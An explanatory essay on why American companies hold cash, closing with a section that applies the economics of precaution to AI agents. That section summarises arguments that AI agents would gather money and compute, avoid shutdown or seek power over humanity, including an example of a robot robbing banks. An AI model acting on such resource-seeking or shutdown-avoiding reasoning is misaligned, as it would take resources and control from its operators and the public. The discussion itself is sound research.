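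Newly listed companies held a lot of cash, but they do not explain the rise, because the average ratio also more than doubled among companies listed for over five years. Foreign profits do not explain it either. American companies could avoid tax on those profits by leaving them abroad, but cash rose at least as much among companies with no taxable foreign income.

### How much of the rise is due to volatility

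Bates and colleagues measured each industry's volatility in almost the same way as Opler and colleagues, but over the previous ten years instead of 20. By this measure, average volatility rose from 7.05 per cent in the 1980s to 16.44 per cent in 2004. For a company with $100 million of assets and average volatility, yearly cash flow would typically have differed from its own average by about $7 million in the 1980s and by more than $16 million in 2004.

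They then fitted an equation to data from the 1980s alone. Its coefficient on volatility is 0.2334, which means that a company in an industry with one more percentage point of volatility had a cash ratio 0.23 points higher, if it was otherwise similar. The rise in volatility would therefore increase the cash ratio by

0.2334 × (16.44 − 7.05) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

For the company with $100 million of assets, this comes to $2.2 million, or roughly a sixth of the total increase of about $13.5 million.

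Declines in inventories and unpaid customer bills had a slightly larger effect. Inventories fell from 19.9 per cent of assets in the 1980s to 12.1 per cent in 2000–2004, and unpaid bills from 20.3 to 15.1 per cent. After subtracting short-term debts, the total fell by more than 10 per cent of assets. Its coefficient is −0.2339, so the fall accounts for at least 2.3 points of extra cash. Lower capital spending came third. Higher research spending and lower debt also contributed, mainly among companies that paid no dividends. For those companies, capital spending, research and debt together accounted for about 4 points.

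The fall in inventories only partly reflects precaution. A toy maker with a full warehouse already has a kind of reserve, because it can sell those toys without making more. If it learns to make toys to order and keeps the money it used to spend on stock, its cash rises but its total reserve does not. More of that reserve is now cash, which it can spend on anything.

Using only relationships from the 1980s and companies' later characteristics, the equation predicted the average cash ratio in 2004 to within about half a percentage point. If companies had come to prefer holding more cash, they should have held more than the equation predicted. When Bates and colleagues fitted a single equation to all the years and let each decade have its own starting level, the level was lower in the 1990s and 2000s, so companies with unchanged characteristics would have held less cash than in the 1980s.

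This average includes some large errors. The equation underestimated cash by about 8 per cent of assets at companies listed within the past five years and overestimated it by about 3 per cent of assets at dividend payers. The relationship between cash and volatility also became much stronger after 1990, so using the 1980s coefficient may understate volatility's contribution. Riskier cash flow ranks first among the explanations in the published article, but it ranked second in the draft, behind the decline in inventories and unpaid bills.

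### Other differences between risky and safe companies

Companies with volatile cash flow also differ from other companies in ways that may affect how much cash they hold. A drug developer and a biscuit maker, for example, differ not only in how predictable their cash flow is, but also in how much they spend on research, whether they own factories that a bank would accept as security, and whether they pay dividends. Researchers can adjust statistically for differences that appear in company accounts, but not for those that don't, such as how easily an outsider can judge whether a new drug will work.

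Using industry averages solves part of the problem. A company with plenty of cash can take more risks, so its volatility might be a result of its cash and not the cause. It has much less influence over the volatility of its whole industry. But it chose that industry, and the other companies in it share many of its features.

Comparing changes is more convincing than comparing levels. In a 2008 version of their article, Bates and colleagues reported that cash ratios rose much more in industries whose cash flow became riskier. A change that affected all companies equally, such as a fall in interest rates, cannot explain this difference. But an influx of young research companies into one industry could explain it, because they would raise that industry's volatility, research spending and cash together. These studies lack an event like German reunification, which changed workers' risks through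 no choice of their own.

Accounting may also exaggerate the relationship between cash holdings and volatile cash flow. American companies generally record research as an expense, so the results don't appear among their assets. Suppose a software company has $50 million of cash, $50 million of equipment and $400 million of programs it wrote itself. The standard deviation of its cash flow is $20 million. Its accounts leave out the programs, so they show cash at 50 per cent of assets and volatility at 20 per cent. If the programs counted as assets, the figures would be 10 and 4 per cent. A shift towards research can therefore raise both measures even if companies' cash and the volatility of their cash flow stay the same in dollars.

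### Companies that expect to lose money

Volatility describes how far cash flow strays from its average, but the average can also be negative. *Persistent Operating Losses and Corporate Financial Policies* (Denis and McKeon, 2016) examines companies whose operations use more cash than they bring in. The sample covers American companies with more than $5 million of assets from 1970 to 2015, again excluding financial firms and utilities.

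The share of these companies with negative operating cash flow rose from about 9 per cent in 1979 to nearly a third by 2015. The losses also lasted longer. Until about 1990, more than half of the companies that lost cash in one year had positive cash flow the next, but fewer than a quarter of those that lost cash in 2014 recovered in 2015. Among the tenth of companies with the lowest cash flow, the average yearly loss grew from roughly a tenth of assets in the 1970s to more than half after 2000.

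In the 1970s, the typical company that was losing cash was in trouble, with falling sales and a shrinking workforce. Many were wholesalers, retailers and machinery makers. More recently, companies losing cash have usually been growing fast, and more than half of those after 2000 were in drugs, business services, computer chips and medical equipment. Their average time on the stock market also rose, from 6.5 years in the 1970s to 11 years in the 2000s.

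Between 1970 and 2015, the average ratio of cash to assets rose by 615 per cent among American companies with negative cash flow, compared with 95 per cent among those with positive cash flow. Among the tenth of companies with the lowest cash flow, the average rose from 6.5 per cent to over 63 per cent. Without the companies with negative cash flow, the overall average would have risen less than half as much.

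To find out whether these companies had become more cautious, Denis and McKeon calculated how long their cash would last. A company's burn rate is the cash it uses up each month, and its runway is its cash divided by its burn rate. They looked at companies that were losing cash and had just sold new shares. Selling shares had become the main way for such companies to raise money. Their median runway stayed between 6 and 18 months for about 30 years, so they held more cash because they were spending it faster.

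A company like this could need a large reserve even if it knew its future cash flow exactly. Suppose a drug developer with nothing to sell spends $5 million every month. Its cash flow never varies, but if it raises money once a year, it must start each year with $60 million. If its costs double, it needs $120 million. This reserve is more like the money the translator sets aside for her April tax bill than her fund for a broken boiler, because it meets a need the company already knows about.

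Precaution can still explain part of it. If investors were always willing to provide money at no extra cost, the developer could raise $5 million at the start of each month. Selling shares has fixed costs, so even in a predictable world the developer would have a reason to do it less often. But investors may lose interest in drug companies, so the developer might plan to sell more shares after eight months and keep the last $20 million in case the sale fails. Only that $20 million is precautionary. Denis and McKeon accept that companies also save against bad market conditions, and cite evidence from McLean and Palazzo.

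They roughly estimated that, for companies with negative cash flow, the level of cash flow accounted for 30 per cent of the predicted rise in cash ratios between the early 1970s and 2011–2015, its volatility for 13 per cent, and other characteristics for the rest. Research spending alone does not explain the pattern. Among the fifth of companies that spent most on research, average cash ratios rose by more than 800 per cent for those in the lowest tenth by cash flow, but by about 50 per cent for those outside the lowest two tenths.

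This is a problem for equations that assume cash flow has a linear effect. Denis and McKeon found that cash holdings rose with cash flow among companies with positive cash flow, but rose with the size of losses among companies with negative cash flow. The 1980s equation that Bates and colleagues used applies one coefficient, 0.0579, to both groups. That coefficient lowers the predicted cash ratio by about 3 percentage points for a company whose annual losses equal half its assets, even though such companies now hold most of their assets in cash. Companies with heavy losses also tend to be in volatile industries, so some of the cash that such an equation attributes to volatility may be money set aside for expected losses.

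## Taxes, managers and research as other reasons for corporate cash

Corporate cash can look precautionary when companies hold it for other reasons. Some companies set money aside for losses they expect, some multinationals have profits in low-tax countries, and some managers would rather keep money than return it to shareholders. The mix of listed companies has also changed since 1980, which can raise the average cash ratio even if no company changes its behaviour.

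### Cash in foreign subsidiaries

Until 2018, the United States taxed the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries only when the companies brought them home. Suppose the toy maker earns $100 in Ireland, where the tax rate is 12.5 per cent. It pays $12.50 there and has $87.50 left. The American rate was 35 per cent, with a credit for tax already paid abroad, so bringing the money home would cost another $22.50 and leave $65. If the toy maker has no pressing use for the money, it can leave it in Ireland and put off the American tax, perhaps until Congress lowers the rate. It therefore has a reason to hold cash even if it can predict its future perfectly.

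Cash held this way is also a poor reserve. Every dollar that reaches the parent company costs about 35 cents in tax, so in a bad year the toy maker would do better to raise outside money at an extra cost of 30 cents per dollar.

In 2007, Fritz Foley and three co-authors showed that companies facing higher taxes on repatriation held more cash abroad. The effect was small, because their data ran from 1982 to 1999, when foreign tax rates were mostly close to the American one. In *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (2019), Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen found a much larger effect between 1998 and 2008, after many countries had cut their rates. They used a compulsory government survey that covers each foreign subsidiary, so they could separate a company's foreign cash from its domestic cash.

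Over those ten years the American economy grew by 30 per cent, cash at purely domestic companies by 80 per cent, multinationals' domestic cash by 90 per cent, and their foreign cash by 440 per cent. Multinationals' foreign cash accounted for 57 per cent of the rise in all the companies' cash. Much of it was in places where the companies did little business. In 2008, Irish subsidiaries held 13.1 per cent of the foreign cash but made only 4.0 per cent of foreign sales. For Bermuda, the figures were 9.9 and 1.1 per cent.

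Faulkender and his co-authors calculated each company's average tax rate from the countries where it earned its profits. In their equation, the coefficient on this rate is −0.743, so a fall from 35 to 30 per cent changes a multinational's ratio of foreign cash to assets by

−0.743 × (0.30 − 0.35) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. The average ratio actually rose from 6.8 to 12.0 per cent, and lower tax rates account for 4.1 of those 5.2 points.

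The usual signs of a precautionary motive predicted only domestic cash. Among multinationals, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash-flow volatility was associated with 1.6 percentage points more domestic cash and no clear change in foreign cash. Research spending showed the same pattern.

Research also mattered for foreign cash because it gave companies intellectual property that they could easily move to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Suppose the toy maker sells the rights to a popular character to its Irish subsidiary, then pays the subsidiary $10 million a year to use them. This moves $10 million of profit from a 35 per cent tax rate to a 12.5 per cent one and saves $2.25 million a year for as long as the money stays abroad. Tax officials can check the price of copper sold between subsidiaries, but the character has no market price to compare. A 1997 change in American tax rules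 made such payments easier. Companies that both did research and made sales of this kind within the group accounted for 92 per cent of the growth in foreign cash.

### Whether taxes raised the total

Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2012), in *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle*, suggested that a tax on repatriation might change where companies keep their cash without changing how much they hold. They estimated how much cash companies with given characteristics held in the late 1990s and called anything above that level abnormal. In 2009–2010, after the financial crisis, abnormal cash at American companies averaged 1.86 per cent of assets. It had risen only among multinationals, whose ratio of cash to assets was by then over 3 percentage points higher than that of comparable domestic companies.

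Several of their other findings don't fit the tax explanation that this pattern suggests. Multinationals' cash did not fall after Congress temporarily cut the tax on repatriated profits in 2004. Multinationals with high cash flow, which should have had the most tax to put off, held no more cash than those with low cash flow. Companies did not hold more cash after becoming multinational. Multinationals that did no research showed no increase in cash compared with similar domestic companies.

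The last finding is only weak evidence against the tax explanation, since research allows a company to move its profits. Faulkender and his co-authors also tested whether companies had merely moved their cash. If so, domestic cash should have fallen as foreign tax rates fell, but it did not. The companies that became multinational are harder to explain. Possibly, because profits began to move a few years after the 1997 rule change, some of them may not have had time to build up cash abroad.

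### The 2017 tax reform

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of December 2017 largely removed the tax reason for leaving money abroad. It imposed a one-off tax on profits companies had already accumulated there and let them bring those profits home without further tax. Lewis (2019), in *Onshore cash pools the legacy of Trump tax reform report treasurers*, puts the rates at 15.5 per cent for cash and 8 per cent for less liquid assets. Repatriation rose from $155 billion in 2017 to as much as $777 billion in 2018. American companies' total cash fell to $1.685 trillion, a three-year low, according to the rating agency Moody's, cited in PYMNTS's *Corporate Cash Holdings Declined In 2018*.

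If companies had been holding this money only to avoid tax, they should have spent most of it or paid it out once the reform freed it. Using confidential government data, Albertus, Glover and Levine (2025) found in *The Real and Financial Effects of Internal Liquidity* that companies paid about 30 cents of each freed dollar to shareholders over the next two years, mostly through share buybacks, and kept about 48 cents. Companies did not increase their investment in the United States, even those that seemed to have worse access to finance.

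Taxes therefore explain why so much of the cash was abroad better than they explain why companies still held so much of it two years later. Albertus and his co-authors suggest precaution as one reason. Another is that the reform made cash cheaper to hold. If the carrying cost is the tax on interest, as in Riddick and Whited's model, cutting the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent lowers that cost from 1.4 to 0.84 cents per dollar. The toy maker would then add to its reserve until the chance of needing the next dollar fell to about 1 in 36, instead of 1 in 21.

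Managers may also not watch closely how much cash they have. If holding another dollar costs almost nothing and brings almost no benefit, they have little reason to. The 48 cents is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the precautionary part of the freed cash than as an estimate of it.

There is some evidence that the money became more useful as a reserve. *The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act and Internal Capital Market Efficiency* (2025) compares multinationals that held a lot of their untaxed foreign profits in cash with other companies. Before the reform, these multinationals' domestic investment depended more on their domestic cash flow than other companies' did, but afterwards the difference disappeared. This can be consistent with the finding that total investment didn't rise, because a usable reserve can steady investment without raising its average much.

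The tax on dividends also gives companies a reason to hold cash, whether their profits are foreign or domestic. Shareholders pay this tax when they receive money from a company but, as *The Tax Asymmetry Motive to Hold Corporate Cash* points out, they get no rebate when they put money back in. Suppose the toy maker has $100 that it will need next year, and the dividend tax is 20 per cent. If it pays the money out, shareholders receive $80 and must then find $100 to replace it. They would do better to leave the money in the company, even though the need for it is certain.

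### Managers who keep the money

In 1986, the economist Michael Jensen argued that shareholders should worry about "free cash flow", meaning cash beyond what a company needs for all its worthwhile investments. Managers who keep this money instead of paying it out can start their next project without having to persuade investors to fund it. They may also want their company to grow even when growth is unprofitable, because larger companies bring them more pay and power. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after prices rose in 1973. Oil companies kept exploring even when the returns no longer covered the cost, and bought businesses in unrelated fields such as retailing.

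The toy maker's $40 reserve lets it build a profitable production line in a bad year, but its managers could also spend the money on a line that no investor would fund. The same problem could arise with an AI agent holding someone else's money. In 1999, Jarrad Harford found that cash-rich companies were more likely to attempt acquisitions, and that these tended to reduce the buyer's value, by about seven cents for each dollar of excess cash.

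Managers who waste money do not necessarily hold more of it, since a manager who wants a bigger company may spend cash as soon as it comes in. Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011) report that neither Harford's study nor the one by Opler and colleagues found a significant link between shareholders' control over managers and the amount of cash a company held. They add that Harford, Mansi and Maxwell, in *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings*, found that badly governed American companies held less cash and spent it faster when they had a lot. The pattern may differ outside the United States, since Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2010) compared companies from 46 countries and found that badly governed ones held significantly more cash.

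Researchers have also tried to measure how much shareholders value a company's cash by comparing changes in that cash with the return on the company's shares, after allowing for changes in its profits, debts and other features. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, estimated this way that investors valued a dollar of cash in a badly governed company at 42 to 88 cents, and that good governance roughly doubled this value.

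Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020), in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, could not reproduce such a large difference. The table shows both sets of estimates. One measure of governance is how few takeover defences a company has, and the other is the share of the company that large institutional investors own.

| Measure of governance | Study | Value of a dollar, weak governance | Value of a dollar, strong governance |
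|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover defences | Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | $0.42 | $1.62 |
| Takeover defences | Halford and colleagues | $0.88 | $1.23 |
| Large institutional owners | Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | $0.88 | $1.27 |
| Large institutional owners | Halford and colleagues | $1.22 | $1.37 |

Some of the figures for well-governed companies are implausibly high. A dollar inside a company can be worth more than a dollar if it saves the cost of raising money outside, but the extra value can't exceed that cost. Listed companies that sell new shares lose about 6 to 8 per cent of what they raise, including the fall in the share price, so the limit is about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.08) = $1.09. A value of $1.62 implies a loss of 38 per cent, but even companies selling shares to the public for the first time lose only about 25 per cent.

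Halford and colleagues also found that the method's estimate of a dollar's value was $1.07 in years when a company's cash rose and $0.15 in years when it fell. Gaining a dollar should raise a company's value by about as much as losing one lowers it. The estimates probably differ because cash often rises or falls along with other news about the company. Investors may well discount cash held by managers they distrust, but we can't tell from these estimates by how much.

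Even a large discount would not show that bad management caused companies to accumulate more cash. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders contributed to the rise in cash holdings after 1980. Pinkowitz and colleagues found that badly governed companies did not hold abnormal amounts of cash after the financial crisis. After the 2017 reform, companies owned mostly by a few institutions, which can watch managers closely, kept as much of the freed money as other companies did. Managers' self-interest therefore partly explains what American companies do with spare cash, but it explains little of the increase in their holdings.

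### Research companies and new listings

Suppose ten toy makers each hold 10 per cent of their assets in cash. Five of them close, and five drug developers that each hold 50 per cent in cash join the stock market. The average cash ratio rises from 10 to 30 per cent, although no company has changed its own ratio.

In 2018, John Graham and Mark Leary reported a similar pattern in the United States. They followed companies from 1920 to 2014 and found that the average cash ratio rose after 1980 mainly because new companies, many in health care and technology, arrived with more cash. Within existing companies, cash ratios were flat or falling. The ratio of all companies' combined cash to their combined assets did not start to rise until about 2000, and large multinationals were responsible for the increase. This fits the timing of the tax explanation.

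In a 2021 study, Juliane Begenau and Berardino Palazzo found that a growing share of newly listed companies were research companies, with low initial profits but good growth prospects. In their model, this growing share explains the trend only if research companies are also less profitable when they list than earlier ones were, since lower profitability leads them to start with more cash.

Bates and colleagues found that the average ratio also more than doubled among companies listed for over five years. This doesn't rule out new listings as the cause, because a company that listed in 1995 with a lot of cash counts as established by 2004. Faulkender and colleagues ran a better test by following the same companies from 1998 to 2008. The average ratio of domestic cash to assets fell by 0.9 percentage points among these companies, but rose by 0.7 points when the sample included companies that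 came and went. Foreign cash rose by more than 5 points either way, so a changing mix of companies can't explain that increase.

The newcomers' cash may still be precautionary. If the toy maker fails to repay a loan, the bank can sell its factory, but a drug developer's half-finished research may be worth little to anyone else. Banks are therefore reluctant to lend to research companies, which gives these companies more reason to keep a reserve. In the 1998–2008 data, companies whose research budgets were larger by 60 per cent of sales (one standard deviation) held 8.1 percentage points more domestic cash. Some of that money was to cover losses the companies expected, as with Denis and McKeon's companies, and some was for emergencies.

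The change in the mix of companies weakens one argument for precaution, that companies added to their reserves because they saw the world becoming less predictable. On Graham and Leary's evidence, companies that needed large reserves from the start became a larger part of the stock market, while the typical company did not add to its reserves.

### How much precaution explains

Precaution explains differences between companies better than it explains changes over time. The equation that Faulkender and his co-authors use explains about 41 per cent of the variation in domestic cash ratios across all companies, but only 11 per cent of the variation in multinationals' foreign cash ratios. Economists link most of the features in the equation, such as size, debt and research, to the precautionary motive. Some of these features also reflect other motives, so 41 per cent is a generous estimate of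 how much precaution explains. Adding cash-flow volatility to the equation for multinationals' domestic cash raises the share of variation explained only from 33.5 to 33.8 per cent, partly because the other features already capture some of the same risk.

Estimates of how much volatility contributed to the trend depend on whose cash is counted, and when.

| Measure | Period | Rise, in percentage points | Part due to higher cash-flow volatility |
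|---|---|---|---|
| Average cash ratio, all companies | 1980–2004 | 13.5 | About 2.2 |
| Average ratio of domestic cash to assets, all companies | 1998–2008 | 0.7 | About 0.1 |
| Average ratio of foreign cash to assets, multinationals | 1998–2008 | 5.2 | No clear effect |

The first row comes from the draft by Bates and colleagues, and the others from Faulkender and his co-authors. Taxes can explain little of the rise in the first row, because much of it came before foreign tax rates fell and most listed companies had little or no foreign cash.

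Volatility is only one part of the precautionary motive, but the other parts did not add to the trend between 1998 and 2008. Together, changes in companies' size, debt, research and similar features should have lowered the average domestic ratio by 1.6 points. Among multinationals that did research, taxes explain 4.6 points of a 6.9-point rise in the foreign ratio, while such changes explain 0.6 points. Precaution could explain much more of the longer rise since 1980 than the one-sixth that volatility explains, depending on how much of their cash the new research companies held for emergencies rather than for losses they expected.

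## An AI agent with long-term goals in an unpredictable world

An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that has goals, forms beliefs about the world and acts in ways it expects to achieve those goals. Some researchers argue that capable agents would gather money and compute almost regardless of their goals. Most versions of this argument do not depend on uncertainty, so precaution may explain only part of what an AI agent accumulates, just as it explains only part of the cash that American companies hold.

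### The case that agents would gather resources

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", or tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted, including a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It would try to get more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Nothing in its goal penalizes breaking into computers or robbing banks. It would also prefer to get resources early, because it could then use them for longer and stop others from taking them.

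Omohundro assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains why he expects advanced systems to do so. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing. For example, one that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. A system that can rewrite its own software would have a reason to remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

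Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea more generally. A convergent instrumental goal would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Acquiring resources is one such goal because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything.

Bostrom's main example is a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. Once it can build a space probe that copies itself, it could collect resources from much of the universe with one successful launch. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra resources to compute better plans and build stronger defences there. But Bostrom also says that an agent may find more resources not worth the effort if it lacks the technology to acquire them easily or turn them into something useful. An agent that starts late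 may find that its competitors have already taken everything within reach.

In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes their agent as living in a world of separate regions and deciding how to divide its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources each decision produces. Suppose an agent cares only about region A, but knows for certain that if it spends 10 units of resources in region B, it will get 15 back. It has a reason to exploit B because it gains 5 units to use in A. If it knew it would get only 8 units back, it would leave B alone.

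In 2021, Alexander Turner and his co-authors proved a theorem about keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their model, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Turner's team swapped the rewards between states in every possible way and counted how often each choice was best, without assuming that any particular state was valuable. They proved that one choice is best at least as often as another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's.

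For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states and stay in any of them. The shutdown state and the three others have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so shutting down is best in only six of the 24 possible orders.

Turner and his co-authors also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The uncertainty in their theorem also differs from the kind that makes households save. An observer doesn't know which states the agent values, but the agent may know exactly where every move leads. It enters the room because something it wants is probably there, not as a precaution.

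### Robust plans and control of resources

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, base their account on events that an agent cannot foresee. They imagine two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has enough money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, only she can still get there. The money is useful because it lets her change her plan. Her taxi money is a small liquid reserve, like the translator's $12,000.

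Levinstein and Rushing think that discussions of AI often confuse three meanings of "power":

- **Resource control power** is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. The President of the United States has a great deal of it.
- **Goal robust power** is being well placed to achieve a particular goal however events turn out. The traveller with taxi money has more of it than her companion.
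- **Goal agnostic power** is being well placed to achieve many different goals, from the point of view of an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has. Survival provides a lot of it and money somewhat less. Being president helps with many goals, but not with playing professional baseball or avoiding journalists.

They expect capable agents with distant goals to seek goal-robust power. A chess player cannot foresee the whole game from the opening, so she tries to control the centre of the board, which helps against most of her opponent's replies. Someone who wants a job in technology might take a computer science degree, which will still be useful if Netflix goes bankrupt. By contrast, a person with bread and cheese in the kitchen can foresee every step of making a sandwich and needs no such preparation.

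Whether a robust plan involves controlling resources depends on the agent's goal and abilities. Money is of little use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is much more useful to someone who can drive. A great mathematician needs enough money for food and shelter, and she would cross the street to collect $10 million. But she might not want to spend years getting rich when she could be proving theorems.

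One of their examples is an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. Turning the universe into computers might be the fastest way, but a rival superintelligence or a cosmic disaster could wreck the plan, so the AI might do better to fill the galaxy with hardy microbes that calculate π. Rather than seize chip factories, it might also make sure there is an economy that can keep producing chips, improve their design and survive environmental damage.

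These examples show that a robust plan need not involve hoarding, but they don't show that such a plan would be harmless. People might object to a galaxy full of microbes, and an AI that wanted to protect the economy might try to run it. Levinstein and Rushing recognise that taking control could sometimes be the best plan, for example if the AI saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material that they also needed. They estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

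### Predicting what an agent will choose

Tarsney asks how much an observer can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose one option gives the agent all the possibilities of another and also lets it improve its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility will choose that option, and may accept some loss or risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or compute could have this effect. But he considers this an idealisation, because real choices nearly always involve giving something up.

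When an agent has to give something up, there may be no way to say which option provides more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest with a chance of 1/6.

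| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of making one more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent this is can't predict its choice. Tarsney does not apply the example to reserves, but keeping a reserve is similar to ruling out the worst outcome, while spending everything on one promising project is similar to making the best outcome more likely. An agent that is satisfied as long as nothing goes badly wrong therefore has more use for a reserve than one that cares only about a rare, great success.

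Gallow finds in *Instrumental Convergence?* that even agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance. Keeping money for emergencies could be such a choice, but so could spending it to finish the job today.

According to Tarsney, an agent is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find this tempting unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to try. Agents are much harder to predict in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

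Thorstad objects to an earlier step in the argument, Bostrom's inference that because some things would help with many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent may likewise have other goals that stop it from taking resources it could use.

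He also doubts that counting options can predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state in Turner and his co-authors' model with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, it offers more options than anywhere else, so the theorem favours going there and staying. If agents really did this, their designers would have an easy way to keep them from causing harm. But if an intelligent agent would realise that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is also a poor guide to its choices in the original model.

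Thorstad adds that training does not assign values to an agent at random. There are many ways to harm someone, but a well-brought-up person is unlikely to choose any of them. This reply depends on training working reasonably well. As evidence that it does, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent with money and compute would use them.

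His bank example has less force against a modest reserve. Someone with strong scruples can still have a savings account, and an agent might be able to build a reserve just by not spending its whole budget.

### Productive resources and idle ones

The economics of precaution helps with the question of how much an AI would keep unspent and why, which is narrower than whether it would seek power. Applying the economics to AI is still an inference.

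The chess robot's chips are like the translator's equipment, because the robot would need them to play chess even if it could foresee everything. Money set aside for a tutor who starts next month is like the translator's tax money. Only what the robot keeps for unexpected events, such as a server failure or a sudden rise in electricity prices, is precautionary. The backup systems and defences that Bostrom describes are also precautionary, but they are not liquid, because the agent could not easily turn a wall around its data centre into money for an electricity bill.

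The two reasons for having resources conflict. Omohundro proposes a "resource balance principle", under which an agent should divide its resources so that the last unit put to each use contributes equally to its goal. Holding a reserve is one of those uses. The more an agent could achieve by putting a dollar to work, the more it loses by leaving the dollar idle. In the toy maker's case, a dollar of reserve cost 2 cents to hold and saved 15 cents on average. An AI agent in the same position that could earn 20 cents by investing the dollar would hold no reserve. A fast-growing agent might therefore have a huge number of chips and hardly any spare cash.

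### Goals that make an agent prudent

An agent will keep a reserve only if it expects a dollar to be worth more in some difficult future than it is now. Prudence is one possible reason for that difference. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and can buy the same number with every dollar, is risk-neutral. As long as it can always raise money at no extra cost, uncertainty gives it no reason to save.

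Other goals make an agent prudent even if it has no feelings about risk. Suppose that an agent has a different theorem to prove each year and wants to prove as many as possible on average. Each attempt costs $1 and has a 2 per cent chance of success, and the agent must pay for all of a year's attempts in advance. If it makes n attempts, its chance of proving that year's theorem is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The first attempt adds 2 percentage points to this chance, the 51st adds about 0.73 and the 101st about 0.27. Each attempt adds 98 per cent as much as the one before, so the agent has a CARA utility function with a coefficient of about 0.02. Its marginal utility is convex only because each extra attempt is less likely to make a difference than the last.

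If the agent has $100 this year and will have either $50 or $150 next year, it should save about $11. Over the two years, this raises the number of theorems it can expect to prove from 1.661 to 1.669, a gain worth about $3 of extra income this year. The agent has a precautionary motive, but it is too weak to justify much trouble or risk. If the agent had the same theorem to work on in both years, it would have no reason to save, since an attempt would be as useful now as later.

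Whether an AI agent is prudent thus depends on its goals and how money helps it achieve them. We can't infer prudence from the agent's intelligence or from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

### An operator who covers shortfalls

An agent that isn't prudent may still hold a reserve if outside finance is expensive or unreliable. For an AI agent, the most likely source of outside finance is its operator, the company or person that runs it.

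Suppose an AI agent takes over the toy maker's project, with the same even chance of being $40 short, carrying cost of 2 cents per dollar and extra cost of 30 cents per dollar borrowed. But the agent's operator will usually cover a shortfall for free.

Let r be the probability that the operator pays when the agent is short. A dollar of reserve saves 30 cents only if the agent is short and the operator fails to pay, so on average it saves

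½ × (1 − r) × 30 cents.

This exceeds the carrying cost of 2 cents only if r is below 1 − 2/15, or about 87 per cent. If the operator is more reliable than that, the agent should hold nothing and borrow on the rare occasions when the operator fails to deliver.

If the agent cannot borrow from anyone else, the operator has to be more reliable for the agent to do without a reserve. Without the missing $40, the agent loses its whole $30 profit, so a reserve that costs 80 cents is worth holding unless r is at least about 95 per cent.

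| Chance that the operator covers a shortfall | Average gain from a $40 reserve, if the agent can borrow at 30 cents extra | Average gain from a $40 reserve, if no one else will lend |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.20 | $14.20 |
| 50% | $2.20 | $6.70 |
| 80% | $0.40 | $2.20 |
| 90% | −$0.20 | $0.70 |
| 95% | −$0.50 | −$0.05 |
| 99% | −$0.74 | −$0.65 |

These thresholds depend on how often the agent runs short. If only one year in five were bad, a reserve would no longer be worth holding once the operator was about 67 per cent reliable, as long as the agent could still borrow at 30 cents extra.

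The timing of failures matters too, as it did with the toy maker's lenders. Suppose the operator can't pay in 5 per cent of years, and the agent is short in all of those years, perhaps because the same recession hurts both. The agent is short half the time, so the operator fails to cover 10 per cent of its shortfalls. If no one else will lend, the agent should then hold the $40, even though the operator can pay in 95 per cent of years.

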